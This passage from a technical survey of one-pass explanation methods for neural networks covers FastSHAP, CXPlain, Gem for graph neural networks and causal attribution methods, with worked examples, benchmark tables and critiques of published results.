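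FastSHAP needs no finished explanations because Shapley values are also the solution to a fitting problem. Let v(S) be the model's output for some class when only the inputs in the set S are present, and v(∅) its output when none are. The Shapley values φᵢ minimise a weighted average, over the possible sets S, of

[v(S) − v(∅) − Σᵢ φᵢ]²

where the sum covers the inputs in S. They must also add up to the difference between the output with all inputs and the output with none. KernelSHAP, the usual version of SHAP for arbitrary models, solves this problem from scratch for every example, using a sample of sets. FastSHAP puts the explainer's outputs in place of the φᵢ and uses the formula as a training loss. Each step draws some images and sets, calculates the squared errors and adjusts the explainer to reduce them.

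For example, the OR model outputs 1 if either input is on, so v is 0 with no inputs and 1 with either or both. If the explainer outputs 0.8 and 0.2, the squared errors for the two single-input sets are 0.04 and 0.64, a total of 0.68. With 0.5 and 0.5 the total is 0.50, the lowest possible for two numbers that add up to 1. Training therefore moves the explainer towards the correct Shapley values, 0.5 and 0.5, without anyone having calculated them.

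The weights are highest for sets that contain very few inputs or nearly all of them. With 196 blocks, about 9% of the draws leave out exactly one block, which is the only kind of removal CXPlain learns from.

By default, FastSHAP computes v(S) with a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the target model's outputs from randomly masked inputs. The surrogate avoids the problem of off-distribution inputs, but it amounts to conditional replacement, so FastSHAP can assign importance to an input that the target model ignores. CXPlain's masking never does this. FastSHAP can also replace masked inputs with marginal draws or a fixed value, and it estimated Shapley values accurately with all three methods on data from a bank's marketing campaign.

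In tests on four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 inputs, the best sampling method needed at least 200 runs of the model to match the accuracy of one pass through FastSHAP's explainer.

### CXPlain in the FastSHAP comparison

The same researchers compared CXPlain with seven other methods on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, each with ten classes. CXPlain and FastSHAP used the same network architecture for their explainers. For 1,000 images from each collection, the researchers removed blocks from most to least important and recorded how often the classifier still gave its original answer. They averaged this rate over all levels of removal to get the exclusion score, which is low for a good explanation. For the inclusion score, they started with a blank image and added the most important blocks first, so a higher score is better.

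| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP with surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP with zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
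| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

GradCAM and SmoothGrad are gradient methods. The 95% confidence intervals extend between 0.01 and 0.02 either side of each figure.

CXPlain came fifth of eight on the exclusion test for CIFAR-10 and third for Imagenette, but last on the inclusion test for both, narrowly behind SmoothGrad. One would expect this from its training, which starts from the complete image, as the exclusion test does. The inclusion test depends on identifying the few blocks that are enough by themselves, and an error drop is a poor guide to these because redundant blocks can all get low scores.

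CXPlain had beaten Integrated Gradients in both of Schwab and Karlen's tests, but on CIFAR-10 the two methods were level on exclusion and Integrated Gradients was slightly ahead on inclusion. Their ranking evidently depended on the images, the networks and the test method.

This comparison has its own bias, which favours FastSHAP. To avoid off-distribution inputs, Jethani and colleagues measured accuracy with a network trained on inputs with random parts missing, much as FastSHAP's surrogate was. Using the surrogate instead of zeros in KernelSHAP improved one CIFAR-10 score from 0.64 to 0.54 (lower is better) and the other from 0.78 to 0.86 (higher is better). FastSHAP's lead over CXPlain probably comes partly from the surrogate and partly from the Shapley values. A version of CXPlain with the surrogate would have separated the two effects, but the researchers did not include one.

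Both explainers took about 2.4 seconds to explain 1,000 images, while KernelSHAP with zeros took about 18 hours to explain 1,000 from Imagenette. Training CXPlain on Imagenette took 93 minutes, about as long as KernelSHAP would take to explain 85 photographs, so CXPlain is faster overall for more than about that number. GradCAM needs no training and explains 1,000 photographs in 18 seconds, so CXPlain would save time over GradCAM only after more than 350,000 photographs.

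### Cheap, noisy targets

*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) returned to CXPlain's approach of calculating targets first, but used quick, inaccurate estimates of the Shapley values as the targets. This can work because a network trained on squared error learns the average of the targets for similar inputs. Suppose a block's true value is 0.2 and four similar photographs have estimates of 0.05, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.30. The estimates are all wrong, but they average 0.2. If every estimate were 0.1 too high, the network would learn 0.3, however many photographs it was trained on.

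Noise in the targets therefore slows training, while bias makes the explainer learn incorrect explanations. In experiments on Imagenette with a vision transformer, the explainer was much more accurate than its own targets. It matched KernelSHAP estimates based on 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although its targets had used about a tenth as many. For the same total computation, training an explainer gave more accurate results than explaining each image separately, even with only 250 images. Targets from a biased estimator gave poor results, as expected from the theory. When Covert and colleagues gave FastSHAP the same amount of computation, the two methods were about equally accurate, so avoiding targets brought no clear benefit.

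The distinction between noise and bias also shows a problem with CXPlain's targets. An error drop depends on the correct answer, which the explainer does not receive, so variation in the answer acts as noise in the targets. Averaging would remove this noise if the targets were the drops themselves, but CXPlain first divides the drops by their sum, which can introduce a bias that averaging does not remove.

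The classifier in the earlier example gives class A a probability of 0.9. The error drops for inputs 1 and 2 are 0.405 and 0.118 if A is correct, and −1.386 and −0.693 if B is. If A is correct 90% of the time, an explainer trained on the drops with squared error learns their averages, 0.226 and 0.037, which give input 1 about 86% of the total. CXPlain averages the shares instead and gives input 1 76%. More training data would not remove this difference, which is another reason to train on the drops without dividing them by their total.

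### How an explanation can reveal the label

Some one-pass explainers leak information through their choice of inputs, because the network that selects the inputs trains together with the predictor that uses them. In L2X, the choice of pixel came to encode the digit. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues proposed REAL-X, whose predictor trains on randomly chosen inputs and so cannot learn such a code. CXPlain also avoids this leak, because the target model stays fixed while the explainer trains, but Jethani and colleagues criticized it for relying on off-distribution inputs.

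A second kind of leak can happen without a code. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues describe a model that reads a patient's discharge notes and predicts a 55% chance of another hospital stay within 30 days. The notes say that the patient "denies chest pain". An explanation of why the patient might return would give "denies" a low score, because the word lowers the predicted chance of a return. Someone shown only the highest-scoring words would then see "chest pain" without "denies", and the chance of a return would appear to be 80%.

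The leak is worse if the method uses the true outcome to choose which class to explain. The researchers tested seven methods this way on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes. With many of them, a network predicted the outcome better from the highest-ranked inputs alone than from all the inputs. That should be impossible if the selection adds no information, so the selection must have revealed part of the outcome. Errors in the network can produce a similar effect, but the improvement was much smaller for methods that do not use the outcome.

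CXPlain was not one of the seven, but its exact scores use the true outcome in the same way. If removing "denies" raises the model's probability of a return from 0.55 to 0.80, the word's error drop is −0.37 for a patient who did return and 0.81 for one who did not. Anyone who knows how the score works could tell the outcome from the sign. The learned explainer, however, receives only the notes, so it gives the same scores whatever happened later. Jethani and colleagues proved that explanations made without the label cannot leak it on average. Such explanations may still make the model's own prediction look more certain than it is.

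Their remedy, FastSHAP-KL, scores a set of inputs by how closely the model's output from that set matches its output from all the inputs. Because the comparison covers every class, evidence against the most likely class also counts. They tested it by adding the most important inputs first and averaging the log probability the model gave the correct label. On the retinal photographs, this average was −1.400 for FastSHAP-KL and −1.851 for FastSHAP explaining the predicted class, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 25% and 16%. FastSHAP-KL also did better on the heart recordings, but slightly worse on the discharge notes.

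### A clinical use of the exact score

Schwab, DuMont Schütte and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Predictive Models for COVID-19*, applied CXPlain's score to models built from the records of 5,644 patients at a hospital in São Paulo. The models predicted which patients would test positive for the virus and which of those would need a hospital bed or intensive care. The researchers knew the outcomes, so they calculated the scores directly, without training an explainer.

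In the best model of test results, 71.7% of the importance went to a single input, whether a measurement of lactic acid in the blood was missing. The researchers suggest that doctors ordered this measurement because of symptoms that the data did not include. In that case, the patient's condition affected both the doctor's decision and the test result, much as air pressure affected both the barometer and the wind, so ordering the measurement for more patients would not cause more infections.

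The score was still useful because it showed that the model depended on one hospital's habits and might fail at another. The model was also weak, with an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive patient above a random negative one) of 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The figure of 71.7% also depends on how the researchers removed the input. The model received an estimated value for each missing measurement, plus a marker that was 1 for an estimate and 0 for a real result. Replacing the marker with zero makes an estimate look like a real result, a combination that never occurs in the data. Only about five of the 167 infected patients in the test group needed intensive care, so a different sample could easily have changed the intensive-care ranking.

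### One-pass explainers in 2026

Three papers from 2026 keep CXPlain's separate explainer but train it to predict Shapley values, or a closely related measure, instead of CXPlain's score. The closest to CXPlain's procedure is *Beyond Surface Alignment*, which explains text classifiers. It first estimates Shapley values for a set of training texts, using the most stable of the sampling methods it compared. It then trains an explainer based on the 2018 language model BERT to reproduce those values. The explainer scores every word of a new text without running the classifier on altered copies.

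Running a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, takes a lot of computation, and an accurate KernelSHAP estimate can take thousands of runs. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) therefore uses a FastSHAP explainer to measure how much such a model relies on language instead of the image. Shapley values suit this purpose because they add up to the total change in the output, so the total credit for the words can be compared with the total for the picture. Measuring how much the error rises when each part is removed on its own could make the whole picture seem unimportant if several parts each show the answer.

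*GRAIL* (2026) applies the idea to time series and reports explanations 33 to 257 times as fast, on average, as its exact calculation. It also reports that its explainer, a convolutional network, failed when it wasn't given each moment's position in the series. Without positions, the network treats every moment alike, and it predicted the average of its targets for every example. Comparing the explainer's outputs with exact scores on a few examples would reveal this fault. Checking whether several explainers agree would not, since they could all converge to the same average.

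For such failures, Monteiro Paes and colleagues let users choose what fraction of explanations get extra computation, starting with those on which repeated training runs disagree most. Chatbots add another difficulty because they can continue a prompt in countless ways, whereas a text classifier has a fixed list of labels. Someone has to choose which output to explain, such as the probability of a particular answer, before an explainer can learn to score the words that led to it.

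## Gem: error drops for the edges of a graph

CXPlain scores blocks of pixels, which are in the same places in every photograph. Molecules and payment records are graphs, sets of nodes joined by edges, with no such fixed layout. Explaining a prediction about a graph usually means identifying which edges mattered. *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Lan and Li, 2021) applies the error-drop score to edges in a method called Gem. Like CXPlain, Gem removes one part of the input at a time, measures the rise in loss, and trains an explainer to reproduce the result. Because edges depend on one another more than pixels do, Gem adds a search between the scoring and the training.

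### How a graph neural network makes a prediction

In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a list of numbers for each node, such as a code for the type of atom, and revises these numbers in several layers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, divide the work of each layer into three steps:

1. For each pair of connected nodes, the network computes a message from the two nodes' current numbers.
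2. For each node, it combines the messages from the neighbours, for example by averaging them.
3. It uses the combined message to update the node's own numbers.

After one layer, a node's numbers reflect its neighbours, and after two they also reflect its neighbours' neighbours. A network with three layers cannot use anything more than three steps away from the node it classifies. The part of the graph it can use is called the computation graph. This part and the network's weights fully determine the prediction, so deleting everything else in the graph would leave the output unchanged. When a network classifies a whole graph, such as a molecule, it combines the numbers of all the nodes, so the computation graph is the entire graph.

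As with CXPlain, this covers only the model's output. Gem's score also depends on the correct label, which may depend on things outside the graph.

The main alternatives to Gem are two earlier explainers, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. Ying and colleagues' GNNExplainer gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights until a small subgraph is enough for the GNN to make the same prediction. It must repeat this process for each new prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains one network to score edges for many predictions. That network needs the numbers that the GNN computes internally for each node, whereas Gem needs only the GNN's outputs.

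### Why edges are not independent

Gem computes the loss on the whole computation graph, deletes one edge and computes the loss again. The GNN receives the graph as a table with a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 for every other pair, so Gem can delete an edge by changing its entry to 0 and needs no stand-in value. The reduced graph can still be off-distribution. For example, deleting a bond can break a carbon ring and leave a molecule that could not exist.

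Edges affect one another's scores in at least two ways. If the network averages its messages, deleting one edge gives the others more weight. For example, if four neighbours send messages of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and deleting one of the zeros raises it to 0.33. Cycles also let a message reach the same node by more than one route. Ying and colleagues note that an edge may matter only because another path completes a cycle with it, so separate scores for the edge and the path cannot describe their joint effect.

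A small example shows how badly single deletions can fail. Suppose a GNN predicts whether accounts are fraudulent. Account T has exchanged payments with A, B and D, and both A and B have exchanged payments with C, a known fraudster. Each account starts with the number 1 if it is a known fraudster and 0 otherwise. In each of two layers, the network replaces an account's number with the largest number held by that account or any of its neighbours. It then predicts a fraud probability for T of 0.9 if T's final number is 1, and 0.2 if it is 0.

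The 1 from C reaches A and B in the first layer and T in the second, so the probability is 0.9. T is fraudulent, so the loss is 0.105. Deleting any single edge leaves at least one route from C to T, so all five error drops are zero and can't be used to rank the edges. If the explanation may contain two edges, only 2 of the 10 possible pairs connect T to C. Requiring the two edges to touch leaves 6 pairs, but 4 of those still don't connect T to C, such as T–A with T–B.

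### Searching for a subgraph

Gem's search deals with this by measuring the loss again after each deletion. K is the number of edges that the explanation may contain.

1. Sort the edges from the smallest error drop to the largest.
2. Delete the first edge. If the explanation has to be connected, also discard everything outside the largest connected piece.
3. If the loss does not rise, leave the edge out. If it does rise, put the edge back and record the rise as its weight.
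4. Go on to the next edge, using the reduced graph.
5. At the end, delete the edges with the lowest weights until about K remain, again keeping only the largest piece if necessary.

In the fraud example all the error drops are equal, so the order is arbitrary. One possible run is:

| Edge | Probability of fraud without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| T–D | 0.9 | Delete |
| T–A | 0.9 | Delete |
| A–C | 0.9 | Delete |
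| T–B | 0.2 | Keep, with weight 1.504 |
| B–C | 0.2 | Keep, with weight 1.504 |

The search has found a route that explains the prediction, which the original scores could not. But if it had tried T–B before T–A, it would have kept the route through A instead. Someone who sees only the result would conclude that B mattered and A did not, although the GNN treats them identically.

Lin and colleagues require an explanation to be connected for molecules that cause mutations, because it should be a group of bonded atoms, but not for graphs of cells in a tissue sample, where several separate clusters may matter. When the GNN classifies a single node, the rule keeps the largest connected piece even if that piece doesn't include the node, although edges with no path to the node cannot affect its prediction.

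The printed algorithm also subtracts the losses in the wrong order, so the most important edges get the most negative weights and the last step would delete them first. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the subgraphs Lin and colleagues obtained from the search preserve the predictions well.

The search still relies on the assumption that edges can be judged separately, which Lin and colleagues state in their appendix. Their next method, *OrphicX* (2022), drops this assumption because it "might be problematic" for graphs.

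### Training the explainer

The explainer is a graph autoencoder. A three-layer GNN turns each node into a vector of 16 numbers. The score for an edge is the sigmoid of the dot product of its two nodes' vectors, so a product of 2 gives a score of 0.88 and a product of −2 gives 0.12. Training reduces the squared difference between these scores and the weights from the search.

The explainer also needs input that identifies the node whose prediction it is explaining. Lin and colleagues label each node with its distance from this target node, which is 0 for T, 1 for A, B and D, and 2 for C. To explain predictions about whole graphs, they use labels that describe each node's position in the graph's structure.

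In the fraud example, A and B have the same neighbours and the same distance from T, so the explainer must give them the same vector. It therefore cannot learn that T–B has a weight of 1.504 and T–A a weight of 0. At best, it can give each edge of the two routes the average, about 0.75. That describes the GNN more fairly than the search did, but the choice of the top two edges is again arbitrary.

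### Accuracy on four datasets

Lin and colleagues tested Gem on two artificial datasets and two real ones. BA-Shapes is a random network of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached, and the GNN predicts whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or not in a house. Tree-Cycles is a tree with 80 six-node rings attached, and the GNN predicts whether a node belongs to a ring. Mutag contains 4,337 molecules, some of which cause mutations in *Salmonella* bacteria, and NCI1 contains 4,110 compounds that researchers screened for activity against cancer cells.

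To measure explanation accuracy, they gave the GNN only the K edges of the explanation and checked how often its prediction survived. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Dataset | K | Gem | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 5 | 93.4 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| BA-Shapes | 9 | 99.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Tree-Cycles | 6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 94.4 |
| Tree-Cycles | 8 | 92.5 | 74.6 | 77.0 |
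| Tree-Cycles | 10 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 89.4 |
| Mutag | 15 | 66.3 | 67.1 | not tested |
| Mutag | 30 | 83.4 | 80.9 | not tested |
| NCI1 | 15 | 56.9 | 59.3 | not tested |
| NCI1 | 25 | 68.9 | 69.6 | not tested |
| NCI1 | 30 | 72.8 | 72.0 | not tested |

Gem performed best in 13 of the 18 combinations of dataset and K that Lin and colleagues tried. The table includes all five exceptions. PGExplainer did better than Gem on Tree-Cycles with 6 edges, and GNNExplainer did slightly better in the other four.

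The results on the artificial datasets support Gem more strongly than those on the molecule datasets. An average molecule has about 30 bonds in Mutag and 32 in NCI1, so an explanation with 15 edges keeps roughly half of them. Even then, only 56.9% of the predictions on NCI1 stayed the same, while random guessing between the two classes would match about half.

Lin and colleagues could compare Gem with PGExplainer on Mutag only for mutagenic molecules, because PGExplainer relies on the assumption that the chemical group NO₂ or NH₂ marks a molecule as mutagenic. With 15 edges, Gem scored 64.0% on these molecules and PGExplainer 22.5%. The assumption is doubtful, since 32% of the non-mutagenic molecules also contain one of the groups.

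The paper's abstract gives a relative gain in accuracy of up to 30%. This figure comes from BA-Shapes with 5 edges, where Gem's accuracy of 93.4 is 30% higher than PGExplainer's 71.9. The text, however, describes it as a gain over GNNExplainer, which scored 82.4, and the gain over that score is 13%. The results also include a gain well above 30%, on Tree-Cycles with 6 edges, where Gem's accuracy was six times GNNExplainer's.

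### Speed, and what the explainer loses

Lin and colleagues also report the time that each method needs to explain one prediction, in milliseconds:

| Method | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Mutag | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 265.2 | 204.5 | 257.6 | 259.8 |
| PGExplainer | 6.7 | 6.5 | 5.5 | not tested |
| Gem | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The paper's claim that Gem is up to 110 times as fast matches the comparison with PGExplainer on Mutag. The times in that comparison exclude the search and the training of the explainer. The search took 90 seconds for 1,000 Mutag molecules and 186 seconds for 3,000 NCI1 compounds, or 90 and 62 milliseconds each. The search alone, without a trained explainer, is therefore still faster than GNNExplainer.

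The search is also far more accurate than the explainer that learns from it. With 15 edges, the search's subgraphs scored 90.7% on Mutag and 82.0% on NCI1, compared with 66.3% and 56.9% for the explainer's. With 30 edges, the figures were 95.8% and 97.1%, compared with 83.4% and 72.8%. Some of this difference may arise because the search uses the correct labels, which the explainer never receives. Still, most of Gem's weakness on molecules seems to come from predicting the subgraphs, and anyone who has the labels would do better to run the search. Lin and colleagues say that the explainer is unnecessary when labels are available, as Schwab and Karlen did for CXPlain.

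### Necessary edges and sufficient subgraphs

An edge is necessary for a prediction if deleting it changes the prediction, and a subgraph is sufficient if the GNN makes the same prediction from the subgraph alone. The error-drop score measures something close to necessity, while Lin and colleagues' accuracy test measures sufficiency. In the fraud example, no single edge is necessary, but T–B and B–C together are sufficient.

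The search partly closes this gap by checking the loss of the shrinking subgraph at every step, but the last step cuts the subgraph to K edges without checking the loss again. The explainer then trains on edge weights alone, and the GNN does not run on the subgraphs it proposes until the final test.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *ACGAN-GNNExplainer*, measured both properties while testing a method of their own. They deleted the explanation from the graph and recorded the fall in the GNN's accuracy, which should be large if the explanation is necessary. They then kept only the explanation and recorded the fall again, which should be small if it is sufficient. On BA-Shapes with 5 edges, the results were:

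| Method | Fall without the explanation | Fall with only the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gem | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| OrphicX | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| ACGAN-GNNExplainer | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Gem's explanations were the most sufficient and the least necessary, which is surprising for a method that starts by deleting edges. Redundant routes could explain this. In the fraud example, the search keeps only the route through B. That route is enough for the prediction, but deleting it doesn't change the prediction because the route through A remains.

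The BA-Shapes test apparently used only 34 nodes, since all its figures are multiples of 1/34, and the difference between Gem and GNNExplainer in the first column is five nodes. On Tree-Cycles, Gem did worse than Lin and colleagues had reported, with accuracies from 71% to 89% instead of 86% to 95%. Its accuracy even fell from 83% to 71% when the explanation grew from 7 edges to 8, so Gem's results may vary considerably from one training run to another.

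Li and colleagues also cite Granger for their method, but they score each edge by the change in the predicted probability, so they don't need the correct answer. They train one network to generate explanations and a second to distinguish them from explanations based on the scores. The generated subgraphs did not preserve the GNN's predictions well enough, so Li and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the GNN's output on the subgraph and on the full graph, which trains the explainer directly for sufficiency. When explanations kept half the edges of each NCI1 compound, accuracy was 65.7% for their method and 56.5% for Gem.

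### Explaining fraud flags on Bitcoin payments

Nguyen, Boersma and Acar (2025), in *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks*, adapted Gem's search to a GNN called SAGE-FIN, which flags Bitcoin wallets and transactions as fraudulent. Their dataset, Elliptic++, has 822,942 wallets and 203,769 transactions as nodes, and edges connect each wallet to the transactions it took part in. About 2% of the nodes have a fraud label, and most have no label. SAGE-FIN learns the network's structure from all the nodes and learns to recognise fraud from the labelled ones.

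To explain a flag, Nguyen and colleagues delete each edge within four steps of the node and record the change in loss. They keep the 10 edges that raise the loss most, provided that these form a connected subgraph containing the node, which closes the gap in Gem's rule. They don't train an explainer. As they describe it, the procedure also compares each deletion with the full graph instead of updating the graph after each deletion. It would find no edges in the fraud example, where no single deletion raises the loss.

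The procedure also needs a label to compute the loss, so it cannot be applied to unlabelled nodes, which are the ones an investigator most wants to know about. Scoring the change in the model's output instead would remove the need for a label.

Nguyen and colleagues show explanations for only two cases. In one, SAGE-FIN gave a wallet a 0.84 probability of fraud from the full graph, 0.891 from the 10 chosen edges and 0.96 from the top 6. They take the closeness of the first two figures as proof that the 10 edges drove the decision. The rise in probability is just as informative, because the method keeps only edges that support the label. An auditor who sees the six-edge subgraph therefore sees a stronger case for fraud than the model's output on the full graph supports, much as "chest pain" without "denies" made another hospital stay look more likely.

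SAGE-FIN detected fraud with F1 scores of 0.806 for wallets and 0.807 for transactions, compared with 0.887 and 0.920 for the decision-tree program XGBoost. An F1 score should lie between precision (the share of flagged cases that are fraud) and recall (the share of frauds that the model flags), but both of SAGE-FIN's F1 scores are higher than its reported precision and recall. For wallets, the reported precision of 0.802 and recall of 0.775 imply an F1 score of about 0.79.

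Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes could distort their explanations. They also acknowledge that SAGE-FIN ignores time, although the data cover 49 two-week periods. This omission is odd for a method that appeals to Granger causality.

### Diagnosis from brain networks

CI-GNN (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2023) builds the explanation into the model, as attentive mixtures of experts do. It uses brain scans to distinguish patients with a psychiatric disorder from healthy people. The nodes are 116 brain regions, and the edges join regions whose activity rises and falls together.

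The model compresses each brain graph into two sets of numbers, α and β. Only α goes into the subgraph that the classifier uses and that doctors see as the explanation. Training keeps α and β as independent as possible while increasing the conditional mutual information between α and the diagnosis Y:

I(α; Y | β) = H(Y | β) − H(Y | α, β)

Here H(Y | β) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis that remains when β is known, which is also the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any predictor could achieve from β. The formula is therefore an error drop in which each term uses the best predictor for its own inputs, so it is closer to Granger's definition than Gem's score is. The proof in the appendix swaps α and β, subtracting H(Y | α, β) from H(Y | α), which measures what β adds to α. Exchanging the letters repairs the proof, but the corrected proof would still show only that α helps predict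 the diagnosis. The scan was done after the illness began, so an unusual connection could be a result of the illness or its treatment.

A second difficulty is that the network producing α receives the entire brain graph, so the edge weights in the subgraph could carry information from anywhere in the brain, a leak like the one in L2X.

CI-GNN's accuracy was 71% for autism, 72% for depression and 93% for schizophrenia. A support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, reached 69%, 66% and 87%. The schizophrenia data came from only 184 people, so each test group had about 18. Four of the rival methods each have the same scores for autism as for depression, including the standard deviations. This looks like a copying error, so the comparisons with those methods are unreliable for at least one of the two conditions.

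No one knows which brain connections a correct explanation should contain, so Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy only on artificial graphs, where CI-GNN scored 0.88 out of a maximum of 1 and its four rivals scored between 0.82 and 0.86. For the brain data they relied on agreement with clinical studies, but applied this standard unevenly. They dismissed the cerebellar connections that rival methods highlighted in depression as spurious, because the cerebellum mainly controls movement. Yet they called CI-GNN's link between the cerebellum and the visual network in autism a novel discovery, although no earlier study had reported it.

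## Explainers built on structural causal models

The causal claims for Gem and CXPlain are based on drops in error. Other explainers use Pearl's framework. They specify a structural causal model, set one of its variables and calculate the effect on the output. The hard part is deciding what the model should describe. It could describe the network's own arithmetic or the world that produced the inputs. Some graph explainers use hidden factors that exist only inside the explainer.

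### The network as its own causal model

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, take the most direct approach by using the network itself as the structural causal model. A feedforward network already is one, because it is a set of equations in which each unit's value depends on the units before it. Substituting the equations for the hidden units into one another leaves a single equation for the output, y = f(x₁, …, xₖ).

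They define the average causal effect (ACE) of setting input xᵢ to the value α as

ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline.

The first term is the network's average output when xᵢ is fixed at α and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. This is the marginal replacement that Janzing and colleagues defended, with one input held fixed. The baseline is the mean of this average over values of α spread uniformly between the input's minimum and maximum. An input that never changes the average output therefore has an ACE of zero at every value. The calculation does not require labels.

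Take a network that computes f(a, b) = ab, where a and b are independent and each ranges evenly from 0 to 4. If a is 3, the average output is 3 × 2 = 6. The average over all values of a is 2 × 2 = 4, so the ACE of a = 3 is 2. The error-drop score for the same input, with squared error and the average as the stand-in, also depends on b and on the correct answer:

| b | Correct answer | Output with a = 3 | Output with a replaced by 2 | Error drop for a | ACE of a = 3 |
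|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | 8 | −8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, a has no influence because b is zero, yet its ACE is still 2. The ACE measures an input's average effect across the data, which can be a poor explanation of one prediction.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues regard this independence from b as an advantage, and they use the same function to criticise Integrated Gradients. With a baseline of a = b = 2, Integrated Gradients credits a = 3 with about 3.5 when b is 5 and about 51 when b is 100. They call this misleading because a is the same both times. But raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100, so an explanation of the individual prediction should give a different credit in each case.

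Averaging can also hide an input's effect completely. If a and b range from −2 to 2, the average of b is zero, so the average output is zero whatever the value of a. Both inputs then have an ACE of zero everywhere, although together they determine the output. The error drop does reflect a's effect, since it is 4 when a = 1, b = 2 and the correct answer is 2. The ACE also doesn't distinguish the OR model from the AND model. If each input is on half the time, an input that is on has an ACE of 0.25 in both.

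Chattopadhyay and colleagues classify masking and gradients as individual causal effects, meaning the change in output for one example when one input changes. They correctly object that interactions between inputs can conceal an input's importance in such a measure, but interactions can also conceal it in their own measure, as the product ab shows.

### Estimating the average effect

The obvious way to estimate the first term is to set xᵢ to α in every training example, run the network and average the outputs. Repeating this for many values of α takes a long time, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use an approximation:

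E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼₖ Hⱼₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here μ contains α for xᵢ and the average of each remaining input, and H contains the network's second derivatives at that point. For the function ab, the formula gives exactly 2α, because fixing a removes its covariance with b. The researchers apply the formula to a range of values of α and fit a polynomial to the results, which gives the ACE at any other value. On images of handwritten digits, a faster version of the formula took 0.04 seconds per calculation instead of 3.04.

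The formula assumes a smooth network, but one of their own test networks, an iris flower classifier, used rectified linear units. The output of these units has a sharp corner at zero, so second derivatives cannot fully describe it.

The method also assumes that the inputs do not cause one another. They may share a hidden cause, as neighbouring pixels do, but setting one input must leave the others unchanged. Recurrent networks that feed each output back in as the next input break this assumption. For these networks, the researchers set an input and let the network keep running, so that later inputs can change in response.

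Their most informative experiment used artificial sequences whose class depends only on the first three values. A recurrent network classified them with 98.94% accuracy. Integrated Gradients attributed importance to all three values, while the ACE attributed none to the third. The researchers then replaced each value in turn with random noise in a million test sequences. Noise in the third position changed no predictions, so the network did not use that value and the ACE's attribution was correct.

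The ranking of the first two values is less clear. The second had a larger ACE (0.72 against 0.48), and the average error also rose slightly more for the second. But adding noise to the first changed 1,956 predictions, compared with 9 for the second.

### When one input causes another

The inputs to a lender's model cause one another in the world. Suppose the model adds 2 points for each year of education and 1 point for each thousand of income, and a year of education raises income by 3 thousand. Adding a year to the education field alone raises the score by 2 points, but an applicant who studies for another year gains 5 because their income also rises.

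*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) separates these quantities. The direct effect, here 2, comes from changing education while income stays at its old value. The indirect effect, here 3, comes from keeping education fixed and changing income by as much as the extra year would have changed it. The paper describes the total effect as the sum of the two, which is right for this lender but not for every model. If a model multiplied the two inputs, the sum would leave out the effect of both changing together.

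Calculating indirect effects requires a causal graph of the inputs. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) builds such a graph into a gradient method. Ordinary Integrated Gradients moves every input in a straight line from a starting point, such as zero, to its real value, and adds up each input's contribution to the change in output. The causal version, CIG, also trains a second model to predict each input from its direct causes in the graph. CIG credits those causes with the part of the input's movement that they predict, and the input itself with the rest.

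Suppose a wind-forecasting model receives the air pressure and the barometer reading but uses only the reading, which it multiplies by −1.6. One day the pressure is −0.8 and the reading is −1, so the forecast is 1.6. Integrated Gradients attributes all 1.6 to the reading. CIG takes into account that the pressure drives the reading and accounts for −0.8 of it, so it attributes 1.28 to the pressure and 0.32 to the reading.

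The pressure thus receives 80% of the credit even though the network doesn't use it. This would mislead an engineer who wants to know how a failed pressure sensor would affect the network's output, since it would have no effect. But a meteorologist may care more that the pressure causes the reading. Michiels and colleagues describe CIG as "true to the data rather than to the model" and unsuitable for debugging.

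They tested CIG in three settings. The first was artificial data with known causes, where they could calculate the true effect of changing each input, including its effects on other inputs. For inputs with no causes of their own, CIG's ranking matched the true one almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values were nearly as accurate but took hours instead of minutes, and Integrated Gradients was much less accurate. Both causal methods were given the true equations linking the inputs, so this test leaves out any errors from learning them.

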